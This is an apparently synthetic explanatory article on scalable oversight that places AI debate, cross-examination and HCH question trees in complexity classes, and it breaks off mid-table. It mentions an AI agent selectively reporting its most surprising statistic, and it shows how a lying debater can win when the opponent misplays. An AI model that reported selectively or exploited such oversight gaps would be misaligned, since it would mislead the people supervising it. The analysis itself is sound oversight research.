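# Which complexity classes debate, recursive question trees and cross-examination can reach, and on what assumptions

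## Judges, debates, question trees and the classes used to compare them

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that their supervisors can neither do nor fully evaluate themselves. Training rewards good outputs, so it requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. In a game of Go, the rules provide this. For many everyday tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour or at least recognise it. But *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, that no single person can perform or understand well enough to judge a machine's performance. For such tasks, developers can wait years for the results, which makes learning very slow, or they can reward a short-term proxy,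 in which case the system may learn to score well on the proxy at the expense of the real aim.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a present-day case in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and submits a paper with its code. The agent may have computed hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and written up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the whole output directly, and an overseer who rewards the paper anyway also rewards any such selective reporting.

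In several proposals, a person judges only small claims, and AI systems connect those claims to the large question. Researchers have compared these proposals using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. They model the person as a limited algorithm, called the judge, and ask which problems the judge and the AI systems can solve together.

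Three results are central to that comparison. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) showed in *AI safety via debate* that a debate between two players of unlimited ability, before a judge who works in polynomial time, can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and any amount of time. Hubinger (2020) proved in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that a tree of questions in which each reasoner reads only a short text also covers PSPACE; deeper trees reach further. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) credits Barnes and Christiano with proving that cross-examination, in which a debater may question isolated copies of the opponent, extends debate to NEXP, a class that most complexity theorists believe to be far larger than PSPACE.

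### The complexity classes

Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no problems and how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. For an input of n symbols, a polynomial amount stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. An exponential amount may grow like 2ⁿ, or like 2 raised to a power of n.

**P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is testing whether a number is prime, where n is the number of digits.

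**NP** contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some pairs of them, has an independent set of size k, which is a set of k points with no line between any two. An algorithm can quickly check a proposed set, but finding one may mean searching an enormous number of combinations.

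**The polynomial hierarchy (PH)** begins where short proofs give out. In their textbook draft, Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, change the question slightly: does the largest independent set have exactly k points? A list of k points proves that the largest set has at least that size, but there seems to be no short proof that nothing larger exists. The claim has two layers: there is an independent set of k points such that every set of k + 1 points fails to be independent. Problems of this shape form the second level of the hierarchy. Formally, the answer on input x is yes exactly when

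∃u ∀v M(x, u, v) = 1,

where u and v are strings of polynomial length, M is a polynomial-time algorithm, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". Another ∃ after the ∀ gives the third level, and so on. The hierarchy contains every problem that needs only a fixed number of such alternations, whatever the length of the input.

**PSPACE** contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long the computation runs. The lecture slides *Computational Complexity* (Goldberg, 2023) give the formula game as an example. Two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false, and the first player wins if the formula comes out true. The problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win. A longer formula means more turns, so the number of alternations now grows with the input. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning every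 other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time.

**EXP** contains the problems solvable in exponential time. One example is deciding whether a given program accepts a given input within t steps, where t is written in decimal. Running the program gives the answer, but if t has n digits, this can take nearly 10ⁿ steps.

**NEXP** is to EXP as NP is to P. A yes-answer has an exponentially long proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The independent-set problem moves up to NEXP when the graph is too big to write down and the input is a short program that computes, for any two numbered points, whether a line connects them. The proof is a list of points, which may be exponentially long.

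**R** is the class of decidable problems, meaning those that some algorithm always eventually answers correctly, with no limit on time or memory. One example is deciding whether a statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication is true, which takes more than exponential time in the worst case. The halting problem, deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, is outside R.

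Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ R

NP lies inside PSPACE because an algorithm with polynomial memory can try every candidate proof in turn, erasing each before it writes the next. Nested loops of the same kind handle any fixed number of alternations, so PSPACE also contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations (its internal state, position and memory contents), so if it stops at all, it stops within exponential time. EXP lies inside NEXP because a checker that can solve the problem alone can ignore the proof.

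Most of these steps are not known to be strict. Goldberg's slides derive P ≠ EXP and NP ≠ NEXP from the time hierarchy theorems, which establish that substantially more time lets an algorithm solve more problems. The proof for ordinary algorithms is that, given enough extra time, an algorithm can simulate any faster algorithm on that algorithm's own description and return the opposite answer, so no faster algorithm can agree with it on every input. NEXP is also a proper part of R. Since P and EXP differ, at least one step between them must be strict, but nobody has proved which. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, that all levels of the hierarchy differ, and that PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are three different classes. These beliefs are partly connected. Arora and Barak show that if P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P, and Goldberg shows that EXP would then equal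 NEXP.

Nobody has proved that PSPACE differs from NEXP. The theorem about cross-examination holds either way, but the claim that cross-examination makes debate stronger rests on the widely held conjecture that the two classes differ.

### The debate game

The game of Irving and colleagues has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and a judge. It runs in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
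2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

A human judge also needs to be told what to reward, for example whoever said the most useful true thing. The debate is needed for training, but once training is over, developers can stop after the second step and take the answer.

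Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge, thinking of the weather, leans towards Bali. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. At each stage the judge may feel sure but be wrong because a decisive fact has not come up yet. The debate therefore ends when a debater has nothing further to say that could change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii without conceding the game, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

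The full case for an answer is a tree containing every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply, and it is too large for any human to read. A single debate follows one path through the tree, and the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters chose their moves well. Similarly, a Go novice watching two masters cannot evaluate their moves but can count the final score. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a more practical example, in which the first debater writes a change to a piece of software and the second reviews the code for flaws. The judge then needs to understand only one narrow claim about one part of the code.

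The game relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They treat it as an empirical question to be settled for each setting. The game's formal structure is older than its use in AI safety. *Games and Complexity*, a 1998 survey, describes games with a polynomial-time referee in which one player claims that the answer is yes and an opponent claims that it is no.

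### Amplification and HCH

Amplification uses delegation instead of debate. Christiano and colleagues start with a human expert H and a model X that is to learn from H. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion, which a copy of X answers. H reads each answer before writing the next subquestion, and answers Q after a fixed number of these exchanges. H and the copies of X together form the amplified system. X then trains on the pairs of questions and final answers, so that it learns to produce H's assisted answers in one step.

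In one of their test problems, a permutation of 64 items sends each item to another, and the task is to find where a given item ends up after 64 applications. The asker can first request the result of 32 applications, then make the same request about the item that comes back. Each subquestion can be halved again in the same way, so no one has to follow all 64 steps.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only simple questions. X learns to copy those answers. With copies of X to handle simple questions, H can then answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. Each round runs only one layer of delegation, but it builds on what X learned in earlier rounds. If H asks five subquestions each time and the process builds up ten layers, the bottom layer alone corresponds to 5¹⁰ consultations, or nearly ten million. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will eventually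 approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the ideal version of that team. A human answers a question and may consult other humans, each of whom may consult others in the same way. Each node of this question tree sees its own question and the answers from the nodes it consulted, but not the reasoning elsewhere in the tree. Weak HCH lets nodes exchange only plain text of readable length, while strong HCH also lets them pass pointers to stored text of any length.

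Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) states the link between training and tree exactly. Write H(q, M) for the answer the human gives to question q with access to model M. Training pushes M towards imitating that answer, and perfect imitation means

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

A model that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, meaning that amplifying it does not change it. It gives the same answers as HCH, because each call to M on the right-hand side stands for another human with the same kind of access. Hubinger adds that training reaches this fixed point only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time.

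The equation can also have more than one solution, as a reader objected in a comment on Paul Christiano's post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). If the human passes every question on unchanged and repeats the answer that comes back, any model satisfies the equation. The proofs about question trees avoid this problem because the human follows a strategy in which every subquestion is closer to one the human can answer without help, so the recursion ends and the answers are unique.

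Debate and amplification both break a hard question into easier ones. In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues note, an independent copy of X answers each subquestion, whereas in debate a player with a stake in the original question does.

### The judge as an algorithm

Human behavior cannot be specified precisely enough for a proof, so Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false. They give the AI models unlimited computing power. This asymmetry is meant to isolate the training signal. If even perfect models could not learn the right answers from what the judge rewards, the scheme would be at fault.

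With this substitution, the classes correspond to how hard tasks are to supervise. P corresponds to tasks that people can perform, and NP to tasks whose results people can recognise as good. Where a result may hide a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, someone else has to point it out, which corresponds to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The claim that there is a flaw may also be wrong, and each further reply adds a level.

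In these theorems, the judge is designed for one particular problem and then given questions of any length. For the formula game the judge evaluates a formula, and for Go it checks the rules and counts the score. In real oversight, one person or a small group must judge whatever comes up. Polynomial time is also a loose description of a person, because complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, while human limits are mostly limits on size itself. A commenter on Hubinger's post remarked that he could solve any logic puzzle of the standard NP-complete type with fewer than ten clauses but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P.

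Models with unlimited computation are also unrealistic. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that any physical machine will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. They suspect that an AI's advantage over people will come less from computation than from facts it has learned about the world. If they are right, the classes still rank the schemes, but they don't measure the main advantage AIs would have over people.

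Many of the results also use an oracle, a black box that answers queries. When an algorithm uses an oracle, writing the query and reading the reply count toward its running time, but the work inside the box does not. Oracles play two roles in this literature. In Hubinger's setting, the *model* is an oracle that the judge may consult during training, which is how a polynomial-time human can be at the root of a tree of exponential size. Li and colleagues instead treat *human judgement* as the oracle. It answers each question with 0 or 1, and both the debaters and the judge may query it. This fits questions of taste or fuzzy evidence, where no one can write down the rule by which people decide.

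### What it means to access a class

Hubinger's post generalizes the approach into a definition. A training scheme accesses a class C if, for every problem in C, the judge has some polynomial-time strategy such that every model that is optimal under that strategy answers every input correctly. The definition covers every optimal model because, if two models scored equally well and one of them gave wrong answers, training might produce that one. Training a model to imitate the judge accesses P, since a perfect copy of a polynomial-time judge can do exactly what the judge can. Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so a scheme that accesses PSPACE may access more.

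The definition does not limit how much computation the model uses or require that the judge be able to verify the answer. The exact independent-set question illustrates this. Suppose six points form a ring, with lines between neighbours, and Alice claims that the largest independent set has two points. She shows points 1 and 4. Bob answers with points 1, 3 and 5, the judge sees that no two of them are neighbours, and Alice loses. In a ring of five points, Alice's claim is true because any three points include two neighbours, so Bob has nothing to show.

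For a ring of five, the judge could go through all ten triples alone. For a tangled graph of a thousand points, where Alice claims a maximum of a hundred, the judge cannot *compute* the answer. The judge can *check* from the transcript that Alice's hundred points are independent and, if Bob produces a hundred and one, that his are too. But if Bob produces nothing, the transcript doesn't prove that no larger set exists. Bob would also produce nothing if he were lazy, incompetent or in league with Alice. The judge may *trust* Alice's answer only on the assumption that Bob plays optimally and would have found a larger set if there were one. If the judge must instead check an answer directly, Irving and colleagues put the limit at NP.

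## Why a debate with a polynomial-time judge decides PSPACE

Which questions a debate can decide depends mainly on how many messages the debaters may send. Suppose Alice argues for yes and Bob argues for no on a yes-or-no question q. The judge's polynomial-time algorithm H takes the question and all the messages as input and returns 1 if Alice wins or 0 if Bob wins. Each message is at most polynomially long.

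With no messages, the judge computes H(q) alone and can answer exactly the questions in P. If Alice may send one message x, she can win whenever some message satisfies the judge:

∃x H(q, x) = 1.

This is the definition of NP, with x as the short proof. If Bob may reply with a message y, Alice needs a message that survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

This is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the debate about independent sets, x was Alice's list of k points and y was Bob's attempt at a list of k + 1. Another message from Alice adds another ∃, and so on. Irving and colleagues pair each stage with a way of training AI systems:

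| Messages | Alice can force a win when | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | second level of PH | two-round games |
| n, fixed | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 | nth level of PH | n-round games |
| polynomially many | the same, with n growing with the length of q | PSPACE | games of variable length |

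In supervised learning, the model imitates answers the judge can already give, while in reinforcement learning it searches for answers the judge will score highly.

Letting the number of messages grow with the input probably makes debate more powerful. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, notes that if the polynomial hierarchy contained all of PSPACE, it would collapse to one of its levels. So if its levels all differ, as is widely believed, no debate with a fixed number of messages can decide all of PSPACE.

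For any judge and any question, exactly one debater can force a win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, derive this from the rule for negating quantifiers. If Alice has no message that beats every reply, then Bob has a winning reply to each of her messages. Debate therefore handles no-answers as well as yes-answers. Designing a debate for a problem requires a judge H for whom the debater who is right can always force a win.

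### Quantified Boolean formulas

The formula game is the simplest debate of this kind. A quantified Boolean formula is a logical formula in which each variable has its own ∃ or ∀, for example:

∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Alice sets x to true or false, then Bob sets y, then Alice sets z. Alice wins if all three brackets are true.

She can force a win by setting x to true, which satisfies the first bracket, and then setting z to the opposite of y, which satisfies the other two. This works because she sets z after seeing y. If she had to set z before Bob set y, Bob would make y equal to z and win, so the answer would change from true to false even though the formula inside the brackets stayed the same.

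Fortnow credits Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer with proving that deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is PSPACE-complete. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has a debate in which the judge translates the question into a formula, the debaters take turns setting the variables, and the judge checks whether their values make the formula true.

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) proved the general form of this result in *Alternation*. They defined a machine with existential and universal branches. At an existential branch, the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch it accepts only if all of them do. Existential branches correspond to Alice's moves and universal branches to Bob's. Such machines, running in polynomial time, decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which is the classical theorem that alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE.

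Fortnow described the theorem as a game thirteen years before the paper by Irving and colleagues. Two players take turns writing bits, a polynomial-time judge decides the winner, and determining which player can force a win is PSPACE-complete. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (2012) calls every problem in PSPACE "debatable" before a polynomial-time verifier that observes the debate without sending messages.

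Irving and colleagues take their Theorem 1, that optimal play in debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, from a textbook theorem about quantified formulas. Theorem 1 gives only half of the equation DEBATE = PSPACE. The other half, that debate can solve no problem outside PSPACE, follows from the work of Chandra and colleagues.

### Why a debate cannot go beyond PSPACE

Given the judge's rule and a polynomial limit on the debate's length, an algorithm can try every possible debate, one at a time, to find out which debater can force a win.

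For the formula above, the algorithm might start with x, y and z all false. The second bracket fails, so the algorithm changes z to true, and all three brackets hold. Alice can therefore win if x and y are both false. The algorithm records this and sets y to true, keeping x false. The first bracket then fails whatever z is, so Bob can win if x is false. The algorithm erases everything except that result and sets x to true. Alice then wins with z true if y is false, and with z false if y is true, so she can force a win by setting x to true.

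The algorithm has tried seven of the eight possible games, but at any moment it stores only the current values of x, y and z and a short note on what it found at each turn. The same search works for any debate, with memory for one transcript, one note per turn and the judge's working. All of this is polynomial, since an algorithm that runs in polynomial time can use only a polynomial amount of memory. The search can take extremely long, because a debate of only 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible transcripts, more than 10³⁰. But PSPACE has no time limit, so deciding who can force a win is in PSPACE.

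This bound holds however capable the debaters are, because the judge's rule and the length limit determine who can force a win. The search also finds a winning move at each turn, so even a debater who could solve the halting problem would have no advantage over a perfect player with polynomial memory. To get beyond PSPACE, designers would have to change the debate's format.

One such change would be to remove the limit on length. Fortnow gives the example of checkers on an N by N board. If the rules capped the number of turns at a polynomial in the size of the board, finding the winner would be PSPACE-complete. The actual rules have no such cap, and the problem is EXP-complete. The search described above no longer fits in polynomial memory, because a single game can be exponentially long. Chandra and colleagues prove more generally that alternating machines with polynomial memory and no time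 limit decide exactly the problems in EXP. A debate of that kind would be far too long for any judge to follow.

Irving and colleagues suggest letting debaters admit ignorance on questions that a debate can't settle within its limit, if they can defend doing so. Suppose the question is who wins a board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice may claim that the game runs too long to settle. She then plays to delay, while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim, and otherwise it stands.

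### Counting primes in a few rounds

The other half of the theorem requires fitting an exponentially long computation into a short debate. Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of how many primes there are up to 2ⁿ. Testing one number is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them, and even the best known method for counting the primes exactly takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps.

Alice states how many primes the range contains, then cuts the range in half and states how many are in each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. Bob picks the half he thinks she miscounted, and Alice must split that half in the same way. They continue until a single number is left.

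Take the numbers from 1 to 16. There are six primes among them (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven.

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

In the last round, Alice must name either 15 or 16 as prime. She chooses 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

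Alice could have split her total differently in the first round, say into 5 and 2, but this would only have moved the error to the lower half. If she had given the correct counts of 4 and 2, the judge would have seen that they do not add up to 7. Two correct counts cannot add up to a false total, so Bob always has a false count to attack when the total is false. If Alice had claimed 6 and split every range correctly, Bob would have had nothing false to attack.

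Each round halves the range, so 16 numbers take four rounds and 2ⁿ numbers take n rounds. A debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ lasts 100 rounds. The judge checks 100 additions and tests one number.

The same debate can count any collection whose members the judge can check individually, such as the solutions of a logical formula. These counting problems form the class #P. An algorithm can solve any of them with polynomial memory by checking the candidates one at a time and keeping a running total. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains harder problems.

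Exact counting also seems to require a number of rounds that grows with the size of the question. Fortnow describes Seinosuke Toda's theorem that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to counting. If a fixed number of messages were always enough to count exactly, the hierarchy would collapse. Approximate counting is easier. Stockmeyer proved that an algorithm with an oracle for the second level of the hierarchy can get within a factor of 1 + 1/p of the true count, for any polynomial p. Yes-or-no questions about that approximate count then lie within the third level, so a debate with three messages could settle them.

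### The midpoint protocol

Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to simulations. Alice claims that a process reaches a certain state after very many steps, and she names its state at the halfway point. Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Many long arguments can be shortened in the same way, with one side stating what the first half establishes and the other choosing which half to examine.

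For example, let the state be a number from 1 to 16. At each step, the process multiplies the state by 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 17. Starting from 1, it runs through 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11 and 16, so the state after eight steps is 16. Suppose Alice claims that it is 14.

1. Alice names 13 as the state after four steps, which is correct. Bob attacks the second half, because four steps from 13 lead to 16.
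2. Alice names 11 as the state after six steps. Two steps from 11 do lead to 14, but two steps from 13 lead to 15, so Bob attacks the stretch from step four to step six.
3. Alice names 5 as the state after five steps, which is correct. Bob attacks the sixth step, from 5 to 11.

The judge multiplies 5 by 3 and gets 15 instead of 11, so Bob wins. Eight steps took three rounds, and 2ⁿ steps would take n rounds.

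With this protocol, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. Take any problem in the class and a machine M that solves it with polynomial memory S. M has at most 2ᵐ configurations, where m is proportional to S, so it stops within 2ᵐ steps. Assume that M clears its memory before it accepts, so that it has only one accepting configuration, and then stays in that configuration. The answer is then yes exactly when M gets from its starting configuration to the accepting one in 2ᵐ steps.

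Alice defends this claim against Bob. At each stage, they dispute a claim of the form "M gets from configuration a to configuration b in 2ᵏ steps". Alice names a configuration c that she says M reaches halfway. Bob chooses either the first half, from a to c, or the second half, from c to b. The chosen half becomes the new claim, with half as many steps. When a single step is left, the judge checks it against the rules of M.

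If the disputed claim is true, Alice can name the real midpoint, and both halves are then true. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, and Bob can choose that half. With optimal play, the final step is therefore correct exactly when Alice's original claim was true, so the judge picks the right winner.

The debate has m rounds. In each, Alice writes one configuration, so the transcript grows roughly as S². If M has 1,000 bits of memory, it may run for around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but a debate about its answer needs only about 1,000 rounds and a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge need read only a tiny part of a transcript, but the debaters still have to write all of it.

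The method comes from Savitch's theorem, published in *Relationships between nondeterministic and deterministic tape complexities* (1970). The theorem concerns machines that may guess at each step and accept if some sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. *Foundations of Complexity Lesson 18* (2003) states that an ordinary machine can do the work of a guessing machine using only the square of the guessing machine's memory.

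Savitch's algorithm also has to decide whether a machine can get from configuration a to configuration b. It tries every midpoint c. For each, it checks whether a leads to c, erases its working, and checks whether c leads to b, splitting each half again in the same way. The splitting goes about s levels deep, where s is the memory of the guessing machine. The algorithm stores one configuration of size s at each level, so it uses about s² memory in total. In the debate, Alice supplies the midpoint the algorithm would have to search for, and Bob picks which half to check, so the judge never has to check both. Chandra and colleagues built their proof on Savitch's technique, and Fortnow reports that Stockmeyer and Meyer used it in their proof about quantified formulas.

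The judge does not have to run the long computation, but the honest debater must still know the state halfway through an exponentially long run. The protocol also requires each step to have only one correct outcome, because if the steps were random, Alice could choose a very unlikely outcome at every step without breaking any rule.

### Why the full state must fit in the transcript

Alice has to write down the whole state at each midpoint. If she gave only a summary, the two halves could each be true for a different state matching that summary, so they might not join into a single computation.

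In the multiplication example, suppose Alice had to say only whether the state after four steps was odd or even. She claims that it is odd and that the process ends at 14. The first half of her claim is then that four steps from 1 lead to an odd number, which is true because they lead to 13. The second half is that four steps from some odd number lead to 14, which is also true because four steps from 5 lead there. Bob has no false half to attack, even though Alice's conclusion is false. If she must write down the exact number, at least one half is false, whether she chooses 13, 5 or another number.

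A question that is too long for the judge to read is easier to handle. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is about a ten-gigapixel image of the sky, and the debaters show the judge only small regions of it. This works as long as they cannot fake what they reveal, because the image exists independently of what they say about it. The halfway state of a simulation, however, appears in the debate only as Alice describes it, so if she has described only part of it, she can invent the rest later to suit Bob's questions.

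The length of the debate therefore depends much more on the computation's memory than on its running time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives a related protocol in which the judge's time is proportional to S log T, for a computation that uses memory S and takes T steps. Doubling the memory doubles the judge's time, and so does squaring the number of steps. A computation in EXP may fill an exponentially large memory, and the midpoint protocol cannot handle such a computation because Alice could not write down even one midpoint in a polynomially long message.

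### What one path through the argument proves

A debate about 2ⁿ numbers ends with the judge checking one of them. How well the loser played determines what this check establishes about the total.

If Alice wins and Bob played optimally, her answer is correct, however badly she played, because an optimal Bob would have beaten any false answer. Similarly, if Bob wins and Alice played optimally, her answer is false. The judge can conclude much less if the loser may have made a mistake. For instance, Alice might correctly claim that there are six primes up to 16 but mistakenly split the count into 5 and 1. Bob could then win by attacking the 5.

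A false answer can also win. Suppose Alice claims seven primes, splits them into 4 and 3 as before, and Bob attacks the range from 1 to 8. Her count of 4 for that range is correct, so she can answer truthfully from then on. She splits it into 2 and 2, Bob attacks 5–8, she splits that into 1 and 1, and Bob attacks 7–8. She says that 7 is prime and 8 is not. The judge confirms that 7 is prime and that her sums add up, so Alice wins the debate even though her total is wrong.

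If Bob chose his targets at random, he would have an even chance of picking the wrong half in each round, because Alice can confine her error to a single number. He would find the error with probability only 1/16 among 16 numbers and 1/2ⁿ among 2ⁿ. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* reports that an opponent who plays at random can be enough in other protocols, with a judge who also makes random choices.

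Suppose instead that the judge doesn't rely on the debaters at all and accepts a transcript only if nobody could have produced it for a false claim. Any accepted transcript is then a polynomial-length proof of Alice's answer that the judge can check in polynomial time. Problems whose yes-answers all have such proofs are in NP, so this judge reaches only NP. A judge who puts random questions to a single player can get past this limit, by the theorem IP = PSPACE, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the theorem's methods require a mathematically precise definition of the problem.

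## How depth, message length and pointers set the power of a question tree

Hubinger's first list, from July 2020, put HCH in the same class as debate, PSPACE, which is correct for question trees of polynomial depth. If the tree can be exponentially deep, it can reach EXP with only short messages. If the messages can also contain pointers to stored text of any length, the tree covers every decidable problem. All of these results assume that each node is a human who works in polynomial time, like the judge in a debate.

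### Trees of polynomial depth

A tree of polynomial depth can contain exponentially many humans. If each human asks two subquestions and there are 100 layers below the top, the bottom layer has 2¹⁰⁰ people. An algorithm can still work out the top answer with polynomial memory, much as it can search through every possible debate. It simulates one human at a time, saves that human's notes at each subquestion, and erases the notes of the human below once the answer comes back. It only stores notes for one path through the tree at a time, so the memory it needs is the depth multiplied by the length of one person's notes. Trees of polynomial depth therefore cannot solve problems outside PSPACE.

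Chandra and colleagues credit A. Borodin with a bound of the same form for alternating machines. If such a machine uses memory S and switches at most A times between existential and universal branching, an ordinary machine can simulate it with memory of about A × S + S². The first term is the memory needed for the stack of notes, which takes S for each level of the recursion.

To show that these trees reach all of PSPACE, it is enough to evaluate quantified formulas. Each human takes the next variable and asks two subquestions, one for each value. Take the formula

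∃x ∀y (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y).

The tree has seven calls:

| Call | Values set so far | Answers from below | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | false, true | true, since ∃x needs only one |
| 2 | x false | false, false | false, since ∀y needs both |
| 3 | x false, y false | none | false: the first bracket fails |
| 4 | x false, y true | none | false: the second bracket fails |
| 5 | x true | true, true | true |
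| 6 | x true, y false | none | true |
| 7 | x true, y true | none | true |

A formula with n variables takes n + 1 levels and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 calls, and each question contains only the formula and the values set so far.

A debate about the same formula takes two moves. Alice sets x to true, Bob sets y to either value, and the judge evaluates the brackets once, for just one of the four cases covered by the tree's bottom calls. However, the tree does not depend on anyone finding the best move, because the human at call 1 receives answers for both values of x. In the debate, Alice would lose when she should have won if she set x to false by mistake. The tree does depend on correct answers from the lower calls. A wrong answer at call 6 would make the answer at call 5 false, and then the answer at call 1 as well.

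Chandra and colleagues' description of their alternating machine closely fits HCH. A process starts one process for each possible next step, waits for them to report acceptance or rejection, combines the reports with "and" or "or", and passes the result to its parent. Processes communicate only with their parents and children. A human in HCH can combine answers in more elaborate ways and can choose a second question after hearing the answer to the first. Neither ability adds power at polynomial depth, because the memory bound holds for any polynomial-time way of combining answers.

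### A chain that carries the whole tape

Hubinger's first proof simulates a Turing machine instead of using formulas. A Turing machine is the standard simple model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed set of internal states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, where it moves and which state comes next.

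A question tree can solve any problem in PSPACE by simulating a machine that solves it with polynomial memory. Each question contains the problem, the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and the whole tape on either side of the head. If the machine has stopped, the human reports whether it accepted. Otherwise the human works out one step, asks a subquestion containing the new state and tape, and repeats the answer. Induction on the number of steps left shows that this works. When no steps are left, the human can see the answer. If the model answers correctly whenever k steps are left, it also answers correctly when k + 1 are left, because the human works out one step and repeats the correct answer to a question with k steps left. The tape fits in the question because the machine uses only polynomial memory.

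This "tree" is a chain, since each human asks at most one subquestion, and it can be exponentially deep. A machine that counts through every 100-bit number takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so the chain needs more than 10³⁰ humans, although each question is short. Hubinger's proof shows that weak HCH reaches PSPACE, but not that polynomial depth is enough.

Repeatedly halving the number of steps turns the chain into a shallow tree. In the earlier example, the process multiplied by 3 and kept the remainder after division by 17. A chain needs eight humans, who do one multiplication each, to find where eight steps from 1 lead. In a halving tree, the first human asks where four steps from 1 lead and hears 13, then asks where four steps from 13 lead and hears 16. The humans below split their four steps in the same way. The tree needs 15 humans instead of eight but has only four levels, and 2ᵐ steps take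 m + 1 levels. Christiano and colleagues used the same halving in their permutation task. Here a subquestion supplies the halfway state, which Alice had to know already in the midpoint debate.

Both versions need questions long enough to hold the machine's complete state, so they fail, as the midpoint debate does, when a computation uses exponentially many cells.

### Questions that carry only a time and a position

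A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that the humans could ask about one cell at a time, an idea Hubinger had already used for market making, another scheme on his list. Hubinger agreed that he had understated the power of amplification, and in a second post he proved that weak HCH accesses EXP.

The second proof uses two kinds of question about the machine:

- **Time i:** what state is the machine in after i steps, and what symbol is under the head?
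- **Time i, position j:** what symbol is j cells to the right of the head after i steps? A negative j means cells to the left.

A human who gets the first kind of question asks for the state and symbol at time i − 1 and for the symbols just to the left and right of the head at that time. The human can then work out the state at time i and the symbol under the head at time i, which is either the one the head just wrote or one of the two neighbours.

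For the second kind, the human asks about time i − 1 to learn which way the head moved. If the head moved right, the cell now j places to its right was j + 1 places to its right at time i − 1, so the human asks about that position. If the head has just written in the cell, the human needs no further question. At time 0, the human reads the answer from the starting tape. The human at the top calculates a time by which the machine must have stopped and asks what state it is in then.

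For example, this machine adds one to a binary number written with its smallest digit first. It starts in a state called "carry". If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves right. If it reads a 0, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 110, which is three in this notation, it produces 001, which is four.

| Time | Tape, with the head's cell in brackets | State |
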